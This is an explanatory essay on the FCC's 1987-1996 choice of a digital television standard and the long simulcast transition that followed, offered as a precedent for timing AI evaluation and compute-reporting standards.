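# Should AI safety standards wait for better methods? The FCC's advanced-television decision as a precedent

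## What was the FCC deciding, and what is the question for AI?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the US agency that licenses broadcasters and sets the technical rules for their signals. Between 1987 and 1996, it chose a new standard for broadcast television to replace the one from 1941. The early proposals were all analog, but the standard the FCC finally adopted was digital. Legislators face a similar timing problem with artificial intelligence (AI). They can write today's methods for testing and measuring AI systems into law, or wait until the methods are better.

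In 1987 broadcasters petitioned the FCC, which opened an inquiry into "advanced television" (ATV), its name for any service with better picture and sound than the existing one. The FCC also appointed an industry committee to assess the proposed systems. According to the FCC Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service's *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995), about 23 analog proposals came in at first, but in 1990 General Instrument submitted an all-digital design, and three of its four remaining rivals soon went digital too. The digital competitors began working together on a single system in 1993, and the FCC adopted a modified version of it in December 1996.

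### Why television needs one standard

A television signal is a kind of code. The transmitter turns a picture into a radio wave by fixed rules (so many lines to a picture, so many pictures a second, in a certain order), and the set at home has to apply the same rules in reverse. If the set uses different rules, the viewer sees nothing useful.

*Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) describes television as a system with four main parts: the signal format, the programmes made in it, the equipment that delivers it and the sets that display it. Different people pay for each part, and none of the parts is worth much alone. A station has little reason to buy a new transmitter while nobody owns a new set, and a household has little reason to buy the set while no station broadcasts to it. A household that guesses wrong is left with an expensive set it can't use.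 The United States had already met this problem in 1950, when it adopted a colour system from the network CBS that existing sets could not receive. Set owners balked at paying even for a converter, and three years later the FCC approved a different colour standard. Susan Ness, an FCC commissioner during the digital decision, said that people need to know that a set bought in Louisville will still work after a move to Lubbock (*Hundt Sets New Standards*, Washington Technology, 1996).

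The standard in force was NTSC, named after the National Television Systems Committee, the industry group that wrote it. The FCC adopted the black-and-white version in 1941 and the colour version in 1953. NTSC has 525 lines, of which 483 carry the picture, and a set draws them in two alternating passes. Farrell and Shapiro put the real resolution at about 330 to 350 lines, even with ideal reception. High-definition television (HDTV) was the ambitious replacement. The FCC's *First Report and Order* (1990) gives HDTV's goals as roughly twice the resolution of NTSC in each direction, a picture close to 35 mm film and sound close to a compact disc. Extended-definition television (EDTV) was a more modest option that improved the NTSC signal in a way that old sets could still receive.

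The obstacle was limited room on the airwaves. Each NTSC station occupies a channel 6 megahertz (MHz) wide, and Farrell and Shapiro estimate that an HDTV signal sent the same way would have needed about 30. In 1988 the FCC tentatively ruled out any incompatible system that required more than 6 MHz. The contest therefore depended largely on compressing five channels' worth of signal into one, and compression works much better on digital signals than on analog ones.

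None of this proves that a government has to choose the standard. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Television Broadcast Stations; TV Transmission Standards* (1997) summarises the parties' long argument on this point. Broadcasters and set makers said that television had an unusually bad start-up problem, in which everyone would gain from a move to digital but nobody wanted to go first. They also feared "splintering", a later breakdown of whatever agreement the industry reached. Cable and computer companies replied that the industry had every incentive to agree on a standard by itself, and the cable association would accept only rules against interference. The FCC mostly sided with the broadcasters. It worried that the market might sustain more than one standard, which would leave viewers with incompatible equipment and slow investment. It made most of the new standard compulsory and left the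 choice of picture format to the market.

### The question for AI

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, a developer might give a model a series of hacking tasks to find out whether it could help someone break into a company's network. An evaluation standard fixes the choices that heavily affect the result, such as which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, and which tools to give the model.

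Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it is a rough measure of the model's scale. A compute-reporting rule specifies which training runs a developer must declare, usually those above some threshold, and how to count the operations. Counting them requires decisions, such as whether to include a later round of training or the computation another model used to produce the training data.

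For both advanced television and AI safety, the government could make a method a binding technical standard now or wait for the method to mature.

Television itself supplies one argument for waiting. NTSC, the first colour standard that any country developed and put into use, was technically worse than PAL and SECAM, which came about 15 years later and spread through much of the rest of the world. Americans were still using NTSC about forty years later, because by then every studio, station and living room had equipment built around it. This is an example of lock-in, in which an inferior standard stays in use because replacing it would cost too much.

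An AI standard could also become outdated, and probably faster. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US think tank, gives two reasons why AI standards have been slow to appear. People do not agree on what counts as AI, which makes it hard to agree on measures for it. The technology also moves so quickly that a standard tied to one type of system may not be useful for long. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a commentary on the 1996 Telecommunications Act, adds that legislators tend to define the future in terms of what they already know.

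*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of this from Europe. INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive, required member states to put their environmental maps and measurements into common formats. The specifications were designed for static datasets, so the Netherlands had to build costly software bridges to add live air-quality readings. The formats later proved poorly suited to machine learning as well.

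An early mistake matters more the longer it takes to correct, and US rules and standards can take years to write or update. Speakers at the CSET workshop said that a new US workplace-safety rule can take 10 to 12 years to pass through its seven stages. The US standards agency NIST took four years to update its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a pace that Narayanan and colleagues consider too slow for AI. If correcting a flawed AI safety test took even four years, the test would remain in use through several generations of models.

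But slow standard-setting can also be a reason to start early. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes the common complaint that formal standard-setting lags behind AI development. If the process takes years regardless, a body that waits for mature methods before starting will finish even later.

Meanwhile, firms keep releasing AI systems. While the FCC deliberated, viewers at worst kept the picture they already had. Untested AI systems may do more harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. Participants at the CSET workshop heard about an example from medicine, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that was sold after inadequate testing and caused serious harm.

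The other argument for acting early is that developers' methods become hard to change even without an official standard. Each developer devises its own tests and way of counting, builds staff and software around them, and then has a reason to resist change. The California report calls this path dependency and attributes it to early technical choices as well as early policy. Faveri and colleagues cite the telegraph as a success. Twenty nations agreed on common standards in 1865, while the networks were still growing and before incompatible systems had become entrenched.

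Their unhappy case is closer to the AI problem. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a substance in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in an external dimension. This is a precise numerical threshold, much like a compute threshold. But laboratories had no common way to measure the particles, and different techniques classified identical materials differently. From 2013 to 2018, researchers in a European project called NanoDefine reviewed more than 40 measurement techniques and validated procedures that laboratories could share.

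Faveri and colleagues conclude that the same work would have cost less at the start. They may be right, but no industry did the work both early and late, so there is no direct comparison. The episode also supports the opposite reading, that the Commission set its threshold before anyone could apply it. INSPIRE supports two readings as well. Faveri and colleagues cite it as a warning against both rigid rules and delay, since by 2007 national systems had diverged so much that nearly 30% of environmental datasets were unusable across borders. They recommend agreeing early on definitions and measurement, but keeping both open to revision. NanoDefine's software tool was designed to be expandable, so it could incorporate a new official definition in 2022.

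### Four kinds of standard

Part of the difficulty is that "standard" covers several things. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish documentary standards, which set out an approved way to carry out a process, from measurement standards, which define a quantity and its unit, such as the kilogram. Sorting standards by their purpose is more useful for comparing television with AI.

A *compatibility standard* lets separately made products work together. NTSC is one: it allows any American set to show any American station.

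A *measurement standard* specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories with the same sample get the same result. The NanoDefine procedures for particle size are an example.

A *reporting standard* specifies what an organisation must disclose and in what form. INSPIRE did this for governments' environmental data, although its common formats also helped make the data compatible.

A *minimum performance standard* sets a level that a product or firm must reach. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has one for banks whose failure could endanger the international financial system. These banks must hold a buffer of instruments and liabilities that can absorb losses if they fail. The board allows a range, and a speaker at the CSET workshop observed that banks typically settle at the riskiest end of it. AI developers would probably respond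 to a minimum standard in much the same way.

The FCC was choosing a compatibility standard, because a television set can't receive a signal from a transmitter that follows a different standard. AI safety standards mostly cover measurement, reporting and minimum performance. An evaluation protocol is a measurement standard. A duty to declare large training runs is a reporting standard, but it must include a measurement standard so that developers know how to calculate a run's size. A rule barring the release of any model that scores too high on a weapons test would set a minimum level of safety. Two developers' models will still run if they are tested with different evaluations, so the strongest reason for imposing a single television standard does not automatically apply to AI.

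### Older standards as lessons for AI

People often look to older industries for help with AI standards, but neither the CSET report nor Faveri and colleagues discuss the FCC's television standard. The CSET report, which people cite as a history of standards, came out of five sessions that the centre held with another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, between July and October 2022. Its five cases are banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and the approval of medical devices. Faveri and colleagues cover nanomaterials, environmental data, the architecture of the internet, and telecommunications from the telegraph to Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance.

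The Brookings commentary of February 2026 comes nearest. It discusses the Telecommunications Act, which authorised the FCC to give existing broadcasters a second channel for digital service, as Benton's *The Origins and Future Prospects of Digital Television* explains. But the commentary is about competition and does not discuss the choice of a television standard. It concludes that regulators should watch how dominant firms behave at the chokepoints of an industry and leave the technical specifics alone.

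Another piece from the same institution, Brookings' *Three Lessons from the History of Digital Television for Broadband Policy Development*, does use the television story as a precedent, but for broadband policy. It warns against designing future policies around current technologies. Economists have also long drawn lessons from HDTV. Farrell and Shapiro present it as an example of the general problem of choosing one version of a promising technology when several incompatible ones are available. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast Europe's push for early standardisation in HDTV and mobile telephones with the FCC's patience, which they describe as letting the market decide. That description fits mobile telephones better than television, where the FCC eventually made the standard largely compulsory.

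No author has worked out at length what the FCC's television decision implies for AI safety standards. The evidence comes from separate records of a finished television contest and of AI rules still being written, so any lesson drawn from the first for the second is an inference.

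## Did the FCC really wait for digital television?

The usual account is that the FCC delayed its decision until digital television was ready. In 1998 the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Television Broadcasters, a panel that President Clinton had set up, wrote that General Instrument's digital breakthrough of June 1990 was so significant that the FCC "was persuaded to delay its decision" until engineers could develop a digital standard. A regulator who would rather wait for better AI tests could cite this account as a precedent for deliberate delay.

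The panel's dates are inconsistent, though. Its history puts the FCC's critical decisions in March 1990, "when it became clear that a digital standard was feasible", but the breakthrough came three months later. In Benton's copy of the same history, an endnote to those decisions cites an order that the FCC adopted in August 1990.

### Three years without a choice

In the mid-1980s, the FCC was considering giving vacant UHF television channels to two-way radio users, such as police departments and delivery companies. Broadcasters wanted to keep those channels for HDTV. Hopkins (1994) recounts in *The Creation of the ATSC Standard* that they demonstrated HDTV in Washington early in 1987. The only working system was MUSE, an analog design from the Japanese broadcaster NHK, and it needed about 9 MHz, so the broadcasters had to use two neighbouring channels. The Association of Maximum Service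 Telecasters and 57 other parties then petitioned the FCC, which opened its inquiry in July 1987.

That autumn the FCC set up its Advisory Committee under Richard Wiley, a former FCC chairman. Its 25 members ran large broadcasting, cable, manufacturing and computer companies. Wiley later told ATSC (2018), the industry's standards body, that more than 1,000 volunteers had contributed to the work.

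In September 1988 the FCC reached six tentative decisions, which it listed again in its First Report and Order, *Advanced Television Systems and Their Impact on the Existing Television Broadcast Service* (1990). It judged that advanced television over the air would benefit the public, that existing broadcasters could introduce it fastest, and that the spectrum would have to come from what was already allocated to television. Viewers with old sets would keep their service, at least during a transition. The fifth decision limited incompatible signals to 6 MHz, and the sixth was not to hold back advanced television on cable or satellite. None of the six concerns digital transmission or makes the choice depend on how mature the technology was.

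By then, inventors had proposed many systems. Hopkins counts five under discussion in 1986, ten in 1987, 21 in 1989 and six in 1990. Farrell and Shapiro count a peak of 23 in September 1988 and also find six left when testing began. In November 1988 the committee held a week of hearings that participants called "Hell Week". Each proponent had half a day to explain its design to engineers, many of whom worked for its competitors. A proposal survived if the engineers thought it could work and its backers had the means to build it. Most of the others dropped out or merged.

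In April 1990 the FCC's chairman, Alfred Sikes, announced that the agency would choose a full HDTV system that was independent of NTSC and fitted into a separate 6 MHz channel. It would make the choice in the second quarter of 1993. *Digital television and HDTV in America* (Flaherty, 1994) quotes the statement. The 1998 panel credits the decision to seek this kind of system to digital technology, but Sikes announced it before anyone had entered a digital system.

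The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from Cripps (1998), who says in *Confusion, Setbacks, and a Way Out* that rumours of General Instrument's method had circulated for weeks before Sikes spoke, and that they reassured people who might otherwise have objected. Cripps was writing eight years later and dates Sikes's decision to 1990 in one passage and 1991 in another, but the rumours may well have been real. If so, they help to explain why the FCC felt able to ask for so much. They do not show that the FCC slowed down, since Sikes gave a date for the decision in the same statement.

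According to Farrell and Shapiro, many experts thought it might be the wrong time to pick a standard, because any system then available would have to be at least partly analog. If the country waited ten years, they thought, engineers should be able to design a fully digital one. The FCC kept to its timetable and continued to accept entries.

### General Instrument's entry

General Instrument filed its proposal on 1 June 1990. Flaherty says this was four weeks before entries closed, but a Tech Monitor report from the time gives 1 June as the FCC's deadline, and Farrell and Shapiro also say the company entered on the last day.

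Almost nobody expected it. General Instrument made cable equipment and scrambling systems for satellite television, and Physics Today's *Future of Electronics Companies at Stake in Development of New TV Systems* (1991) describes the company as a fairly obscure player in HDTV until then. Many in the industry doubted the claim, and some asked whether the company could have a working system ready for the tests. Cablefax calls the work a secret project in the company's San Diego laboratories, so the FCC can hardly have planned its timetable around it.

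The arithmetic shows why people were sceptical. The largest picture in the standard that the FCC eventually adopted is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. Allow 24 bits for the colour of each pixel and 30 complete pictures a second, and the raw signal comes to

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.49 billion bits per second.

A 6 MHz channel under that standard carries about 19.4 million bits per second, according to the 1998 panel. *The Challenge of Choice* (Wiley 1996) gives a similar figure of "roughly twenty". Dividing the raw rate by the panel's figure gives a reduction of about 77 to 1. The exact ratio varies because encoders usually store colour more coarsely than brightness, which can halve the raw rate, and because sound and other data take up some of the channel. Even so, the system must discard the great majority of the bits.

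Television pictures can be compressed because they are repetitive. Most frames are nearly identical to the one before, so the transmitter needs to send only the changes. When the camera pans, nearly every pixel changes, but a short instruction to shift the whole picture sideways describes most of the change. The eye also misses fine detail in moving objects, so the encoder can leave some of it out. Farrell and Shapiro describe all these methods and note that they required a great deal of computing inside every receiver.

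Twenty million bits per second is still a lot to fit into a 6 MHz channel. Flaherty explains how the transmission method that eventually won does it. If the transmitter sends the bits one at a time, as a wave that is either high or low, a run of alternating ones and zeros makes a wave of 10 MHz. Putting that on a television carrier spreads it 10 MHz to either side, or 20 MHz in all. The two sides hold the same information, so the engineers cut one off, which left a little over 10 MHz. Then they sent the bits in pairs, using four signal levels instead of two, which halved the width again, to about 5 MHz. The final design has eight levels because the extra ones let the receiver recognise and correct impossible sequences.

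General Instrument's rivals AT&T and Zenith soon switched to digital. MIT, which had entered an analog design, joined forces with General Instrument early in 1991, as the Los Angeles Times' *MIT, General Instruments Merge HDTV Efforts* (1991) reported. Within about a year, only NHK was still offering an analog HDTV system.

### What the FCC wrote in August 1990

The FCC adopted the First Report and Order on 24 August 1990, twelve weeks after General Instrument's filing. If the FCC had decided to wait for digital television, it would probably have said so in that order.

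The order is mostly about speed. The FCC wanted to finish "as promptly as possible". It told its staff to work closely with the test laboratories, asked for test data as soon as anyone produced it, and set autumn 1992 as its goal for a final report with recommendations. It confirmed that it would choose an HDTV system and would consider EDTV, the smaller improvement, only afterwards, if at all. It did not rule EDTV out, in case it turned out to be nearly as good and cheaper. The FCC took no position on which HDTV system was best, because it did not yet have full information about how any of them performed.

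The FCC mentions digital television in paragraph 14, where it discusses latecomers. It wrote that other parties might be working on better designs, and that "it is possible that a new fully digital system could be conceived" that would need more time to develop. The FCC did not want to rule such systems out, so it would review new designs "carefully, but quickly" early in 1992 and add to the test schedule any that were far enough along.

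This is odd wording for an agency that had received a fully digital proposal in June. The FCC may have meant a further digital system, beyond General Instrument's, or its staff may have drafted the passage before June and not revised it, or they may have shared the industry's doubts. A footnote lists some of the developers of 6 MHz simulcast systems (MIT, NHK, Zenith and the group around NBC) but omits General Instrument. Whatever the reason, the FCC was treating digital television as one possibility among several. It made room for late entrants, but within a schedule that was supposed to end in 1992.

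### The tests, and no winner

Three laboratories shared the testing. The Advanced Television Test Center in Virginia, a non-profit funded by the industry, ran each system through a simulated broadcast with artificial interference, some of it from a vacuum cleaner motor. A cable-industry laboratory on the same site tested how the signals travelled over cable. Tapes of the results then went to the third laboratory, in Ottawa, where ordinary viewers rated the pictures.

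Testing was due to start in April 1991. That month the Los Angeles Times' *Testing of High-Definition TV Standard Is Delayed* (1991) reported a postponement to July, mainly because most competitors had switched to digital and the laboratories had to adapt their equipment. Flaherty, who helped lead the committee's technical work, estimates that the switch caused a total delay of about six months.

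A special panel met in February 1993 to compare the results and dropped NHK's analog system, Narrow-MUSE. By the panel's planning figures, Narrow-MUSE needed a signal 38 decibels stronger than the background noise, while the digital systems needed 15 to 18, a difference of roughly a hundredfold in power. It also handled interference poorly. Engineers could find a channel for every existing station with any of the digital systems, but for at most 77% of stations with Narrow-MUSE. Cost did not affect the decision, since the five systems would have cost broadcasters and viewers about the same.

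The panel recommended another round of tests, though it could have recommended one of the four digital systems at that point. All four worked, and the best two produced pictures close to studio quality. But each system had visible weaknesses, and the developers had already submitted lists of improvements.

Wiley offered the developers the alternative of merging their designs. He gives three reasons for this. The systems were growing more alike as the competitors learned from one another, so choosing one would be difficult and the choice would be easy to challenge. Retesting would be slow and expensive, and a system that combined the best parts might work better than any of the four. On 24 May 1993 the developers formed the "Grand Alliance", a group of seven companies and institutions working on one system.

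The committee recommended the resulting standard to the FCC on 28 November 1995, and the FCC proposed in May 1996 to adopt it. Computer companies and many film-makers objected, largely because the standard still allowed interlaced scanning, NTSC's two-pass method. On 25 November 1996 the industries agreed that the FCC should leave out the picture formats, and the FCC adopted the rest of the standard on 24 December.

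### Where the extra years went

The targets that the FCC and its committee set in 1990 and 1991 show where the process fell behind.

| Step | Target | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests begin | April 1991 | July 1991 |
| Laboratory tests end | June 1992 | Late 1992 |
| Committee recommends a system | Autumn 1992 | November 1995 |
| FCC adopts a standard | Second quarter of 1993 | December 1996 |

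The laboratories finished only about five months late. Most of the delay came afterwards, when the committee declined to pick a winner and the Grand Alliance had to design, build and test a new system. The dispute with the computer industry took up most of the final year.

Farrell and Shapiro's less flattering explanation for the slow pace is that broadcasters wanted it. An early study for the committee estimated that a station would need $38 million of equipment to transmit HDTV, when the median price of a whole station in the 1980s was about $25 million. Later estimates fell to $10–12 million for the first stations to convert. Stations could not charge viewers for a better picture, and the average household already watched seven hours a day, so it was unlikely to watch much more. Yet once HDTV sets were on sale, each station would have to convert or risk losing its richest viewers to one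 that had, so broadcasters as a group were better off if HDTV never arrived.

Broadcasters could not ignore HDTV, because two-way radio users wanted the spectrum and cable companies might introduce HDTV first. An FCC inquiry dealt with both threats by keeping the spectrum in reserve and discouraging cable and satellite companies from launching a system that the official standard might soon make obsolete. After that, Farrell and Shapiro argue, broadcasters had every reason to take their time. The two economists note that the test centre examined systems one at a time, spending about seven weeks on each. They estimate that, for a few million dollars more, it could have tested them all at once and finished in perhaps three months. America was likely to get a better system because of the delay, but they call this an "unintended side result".

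This is largely an argument from incentives, but there is some direct support for it. In October 1991 a trade magazine reported that Sikes, the FCC's chairman, had warned broadcasters who were urging delay that he could not hold the UHF spectrum for them indefinitely. Not all broadcasters wanted delay. Flaherty, a senior executive at CBS, had been promoting HDTV since 1981.

The theory best explains the years up to 1992, when Farrell and Shapiro were writing, and explains much less of what came later. In 1993 the panel had technical grounds for refusing to choose, and in 1996 broadcasters pressed the FCC to adopt the complete standard while computer companies resisted.

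Fear of a challenge probably also slowed the FCC. It had earlier held a contest to choose an AM stereo radio system and announced a winner, then withdrawn the choice after some broadcasters protested and the losers seemed likely to sue. Farrell and Shapiro think the FCC had this episode very much in mind. For HDTV, it left the testing to an outside body, which asked the competitors to sign statements accepting that the tests were fair. Wiley's worry that losers could contest a choice fits this pattern.

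The remaining explanation, and the one most favourable to the FCC, is deliberate openness. The agency did let newcomers enter, and its committee let competitors rebuild their systems halfway through. Farrell and Shapiro argue that if the FCC had backed a single developer early, as Japan had done, it would surely not have picked General Instrument. The 6 MHz limit also gave every competitor a strong reason to work on compression. But the FCC was running an open contest with a demanding target and a closing date, which is different from deciding to wait.

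The claim that the FCC waited for digital television is therefore wrong about 1990 and largely right about 1993. Digital television got its chance because nobody had chosen an analog system by June 1990, but the FCC had not left the choice open on purpose. Once the digital systems existed, the FCC and its committee accepted a delay of about six months to test them, and then almost three more years to turn four imperfect designs into one good one. By then they knew what they were waiting for, because competitors had already built digital systems and laboratories had measured their performance. The FCC never put off its decision in the hope that somebody would invent something better.

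## What did the simulcast rule require, and how did it work out?

The FCC's tentative decision of 1988 to protect owners of NTSC sets allowed either backward compatibility or simulcasting. With backward compatibility, a station sends a new signal that old sets can display. With simulcasting, it sends two signals on separate channels, one for old sets and a new one that old sets can't read. In August 1990 the FCC chose simulcasting.

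The FCC used "simulcast" in two senses in 1990. A "simulcast system" was any design independent of NTSC. "Simulcasting" meant broadcasting the same programmes in both formats, which a station with such a system would have to do to reach both old and new sets. The 1990 order settled only the type of system. The FCC had not yet decided how much programming stations would have to duplicate, or when NTSC would end.

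### Three ways to look after an old set

The designs on offer differed mainly in how much of NTSC they kept.

| | Receiver-compatible | Augmentation | Simulcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Improve the NTSC signal so that old sets still work | Keep the NTSC signal and send the extra detail separately | Send NTSC on one channel and an unrelated new signal on another |
| Picture on a new set | Better than NTSC but short of HDTV | Better than NTSC, probably no better than simulcast | Full HDTV |
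| Spectrum per station | 6 MHz | 6 MHz plus 3 or 6 more, for good | 12 MHz during the change, 6 MHz afterwards |
| What it locks in | NTSC's design, inside the new signal | The NTSC channel, because new sets need it too | Only the new standard |

The FCC's first reason for choosing simulcast was picture quality. Any signal an NTSC set could read had to stay within the limits of a 1953 design, while a separate signal could use what engineers had learned since.

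The second reason was that stations and viewers would have to change only once. North American Philips and CBS had argued that an intermediate system would make broadcasters pay for two rounds of equipment. It would also constrain the final standard, which would have to work with the intermediate one. Shoppers would have to guess which kind of new set to buy.

Augmentation had its own problem: stations needed room for the extra signal, ideally right next to their existing channels. The FCC's engineers found that only about 79% of stations could have 3 MHz of adjacent spectrum, and about 73% could have 6 MHz. Those figures already assumed that new transmitters could be as close as 100 miles to NTSC ones, the closest spacing that seemed workable as a general policy. The remaining stations would have had to put the extra detail elsewhere, perhaps in a different band where signals travel differently.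 Sets would then have had to combine two signals of very different strengths. Thomson and Sony warned that this would take an extra tuner, more processing and new antennas, and might still not work well. A simulcast set avoids this problem because it needs only one of the two signals.

Simulcasting also needed spectrum, because every station had to have a second channel. The FCC chose it before anyone had shown that there were enough channels. According to the 1993 panel's figures, Narrow-MUSE would have done barely better than augmentation, so the spectrum argument for simulcast held up largely because of digital television.

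### The FTC staff's objection

Economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, had advised against guaranteeing this protection for old sets at all. The FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) concern that year's tentative decision, so their "compatibility requirement" covers both a compatible signal and a simulcast.

The staff argued that the requirement would make no difference at first, because stations depend on advertising and advertisers will not pay for a signal that most viewers can't see. CBS had already lost viewers that way with its incompatible colour system. The requirement would start to matter once many households owned new sets. A station might then do better by replacing NTSC with something superior, but could not until the FCC changed the rule. If the FCC was slow, viewers would go without the better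 service in the meantime.

The staff saw one possible benefit in keeping stations from following one another in abandoning NTSC while the public would still be better off with it. They could not tell whether such early abandonment was likely, and they thought the FCC couldn't either. They recommended putting off the decision on compatibility and considering whether to let the market determine how long NTSC lasted.

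They were even less sure about the standard itself. The FCC could choose early, reserve judgment while the industry gathered information, or leave the choice to the market, and they declined to recommend any of these options. Choosing early could bring large gains if the FCC chose well and the market would otherwise have stalled. But the staff counted more than 20 technologies in development, most of them poorly understood, and a wrong early choice would not even bring the service sooner. Their first question for the FCC was whether a "breakthrough" was likely that would make the country regret choosing now, and 18 months later General Instrument filed its digital proposal.

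On compatibility, the staff were right that ending the old service would be the difficult part. They worried that stations would leave NTSC too soon, but stations resisted giving it up for years. The staff had also proposed letting stations sell their spectrum, which would have given them a good reason to stop using their old channels. The FCC instead lent each station a second channel and planned to take one back at the end, which made delay attractive.

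### The long way to the switch-off

*The Transition to Digital Television in the United States* (Hart, 2010) reports that early plans allowed ten to fifteen years for the switch. In 1996 Congress, the White House and the FCC began to discuss seven, because the government could auction the old channels and use the money to reduce the deficit. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, objected that people would keep their sets for much longer than seven years and would be angry if they had to scrap them. In April 1997 the FCC set a target of 2006 and undertook to review the date every two years (FCC, 1997).

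The FCC also required stations to duplicate their analog programmes on the digital channel. By the middle of 2004 a station had to duplicate 75% of them, according to TV Tech's *FCC Takes Up DTV Transition Review, Part Two*. The FCC dropped the requirement that year, according to the abstract of its *Second Periodic Review of the Commission's Rules and Policies* (2004). Owners of old sets lost nothing by this, because they relied on the analog channel, which stayed on the air for almost five more years.

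In 1997 Congress required stations to return their old channels on 31 December 2006, but only in local areas where 85% of residents could display digital signals. At the start of 2005 fewer than 3% of American homes had a set that could decode digital broadcasts. Perhaps 80% or more already received digital signals through cable or satellite, so the country was close to the threshold only if those homes counted. Kenneth Ferree, who ran the FCC's Media Bureau, proposed counting them and moving the date to the end of 2008.

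The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), whose members did not want to return their channels quickly, opposed Ferree's plan. It estimated that 73 million sets would need a converter box, at about $300 each, for a total of $22 billion. Motorola, which wanted the spectrum released for wireless services, thought mass-produced boxes would cost $50 to $75. At that price, boxes for all 73 million sets would have cost between $3.7 billion and $5.5 billion.

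Congress then replaced the threshold with a fixed date. A 2005 law required full-power stations to stop analog transmission after 17 February 2009, late enough to avoid disrupting the Super Bowl. The FCC had already ordered manufacturers in 2002 to build digital tuners into new sets, starting with the largest screens. By July 2007, all new sets of 13 inches or more had to have one.

Congress offered households that kept an old set up to two coupons, each worth up to $40 towards a converter box. It set aside $890 million for 22.25 million coupons and $100 million for administration, and allowed the coupon fund to grow to $1.34 billion. Democrats had wanted at least $3 billion.

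The programme opened in January 2008, when the ratings company Nielsen counted 13 million households that relied on an antenna and had no way to receive digital broadcasts. By the end of the year people had requested 40 million coupons but redeemed only 16 million. The agency in charge had committed all its money, largely to coupons that had expired or had not been used. It stopped issuing coupons on 5 January 2009, six weeks before the switch-off, so some viewers could not get the subsidy Congress had promised them. President Obama's transition team asked for more time, and Congress moved the switch-off to 12 June.

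Hart thinks the delay was necessary and made the change easier. The Nielsen figures he reprints only partly support him. The share of households that were completely unready fell from 6.8% to 4.4% in the eight weeks up to mid-February, then to 2.5% over the next sixteen weeks. The delay therefore spared roughly two million households a blank screen, but people prepared at less than half the earlier pace. Some probably relaxed once the deadline had moved, and the remaining households may also have been the hardest to reach.

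On 12 June 2009 the last full-power analog stations went off the air. About half of the country's 1,787 full-power stations had already switched to digital. The FCC took 317,000 calls that day, mostly about converter boxes and antennas, with an average wait of five minutes. Roughly three million households were still not ready.

By then people had redeemed 31 million coupons, worth at most $1.24 billion at $40 each. Broadcasters said they had spent another $1.2 billion telling viewers about the change. The government had auctioned channels 52 to 69 in early 2008 for about $20 billion, around sixteen times the value of the redeemed coupons. These sums leave out what households paid for boxes and new sets, and what stations paid to run two transmitters for years.

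Simulcasting did what the FCC had promised in 1988. It kept old sets working for more than twelve years after the FCC adopted the digital standard, and the new signal contained nothing from NTSC. But the FCC started simulcasting without a firm way to end it. The 85% test gave broadcasters little reason to hurry and left officials arguing over definitions. The transition finished only after Congress set a date and paid for converters, and the FCC forced manufacturers to supply the tuners.

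### ATSC 3.0, and no spare channel

ATSC 3.0, or "NextGen TV", is the successor to ATSC 1.0, the digital standard of 1996. It combines broadcasting with internet technology, and its supporters expect sharper pictures, interactive services and emergency alerts aimed at particular neighbourhoods. Most existing sets can't receive it. The FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the “Next Generation” Broadcast Television Standard* (2025) reviews how the agency has handled this problem. In November 2017 the FCC let stations adopt ATSC 3.0. With few exceptions, mainly for low-power stations, those that did had to keep broadcasting their main programme stream in ATSC 1.0 as well.

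This time the FCC did not give stations a second channel, and a transmitter can't send both formats at once on the same channel, so stations in the same city have to share transmitters. Typically one station converts its transmitter to ATSC 3.0 and carries several competitors' new signals, while the others carry its signal in the old format. Each station gets only a small share of the new channel's capacity, too little to demonstrate most of what ATSC 3.0 can do, so viewers have little reason to buy a new set.

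The FCC gave this duty no end date, but it set expiry dates for two related rules. One requires a station's programmes to be "substantially similar" in both formats. The other requires the main ATSC 3.0 stream to follow a particular technical specification, so that manufacturers know what signal to build for. The FCC did not want to impose that specification indefinitely, because the standard might evolve and "stagnant Commission rules" could hold broadcasters back. Both rules were due to lapse in 2023, but the FCC has extended them to July 2027.

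In February 2025 the NAB, which had resisted a quick end to analog twenty years earlier, asked the FCC to set a deadline for ending ATSC 1.0. Under its plan, full-power stations in the 55 largest markets would switch completely in February 2028 and the rest in February 2030, and manufacturers would have to put the new tuners in every set. In October 2025 the FCC instead proposed ending the duty to simulcast and letting each station decide when to drop the old signal. It also asked whether the duty should last until a certain share of viewers had suitable equipment, which would revive the kind of test that Congress abandoned in 2005.

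The FCC's case for ending the simulcast requirement depends on incentives. Stations earn just over half of their revenue from advertising, so they would hurt themselves by cutting off their audience. The FTC staff had made the same argument in 1988. Some evidence also supports it. Stations don't have to keep their secondary channels in the old format, but as far as the FCC knows, every full-power station with ATSC 3.0 has done so. The American Television Alliance, a critic of the plan, replies that stations could use ATSC 3.0 to sell data services and, if those became profitable enough, might switch before their viewers were ready. Gray, a large station owner, answers that data would only supplement television, although it cites projections that data could bring in about 20% of station revenue by 2029.

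Few viewers are ready for ATSC 3.0 now. Manufacturers and retailers had sold about 14 million compatible sets and 300,000 converters by the end of 2024. Keys (2026) reports in *LPTV group pushes back against Sinclair's NextGen TV proposal* that the trade association for low-power stations claims 85 to 90% of viewers have no ATSC 3.0 receiver. The association wants its members exempt from any mandate, but the sales figures also suggest that most viewers lack one. Its estimate is not comparable with Nielsen's 2.5%, which left out homes that relied on cable or satellite. Those homes may be less protected this time, because the FCC knows of no cable or satellite company that carries ATSC 3.0 signals, and the cable industry says its networks would need costly changes first.

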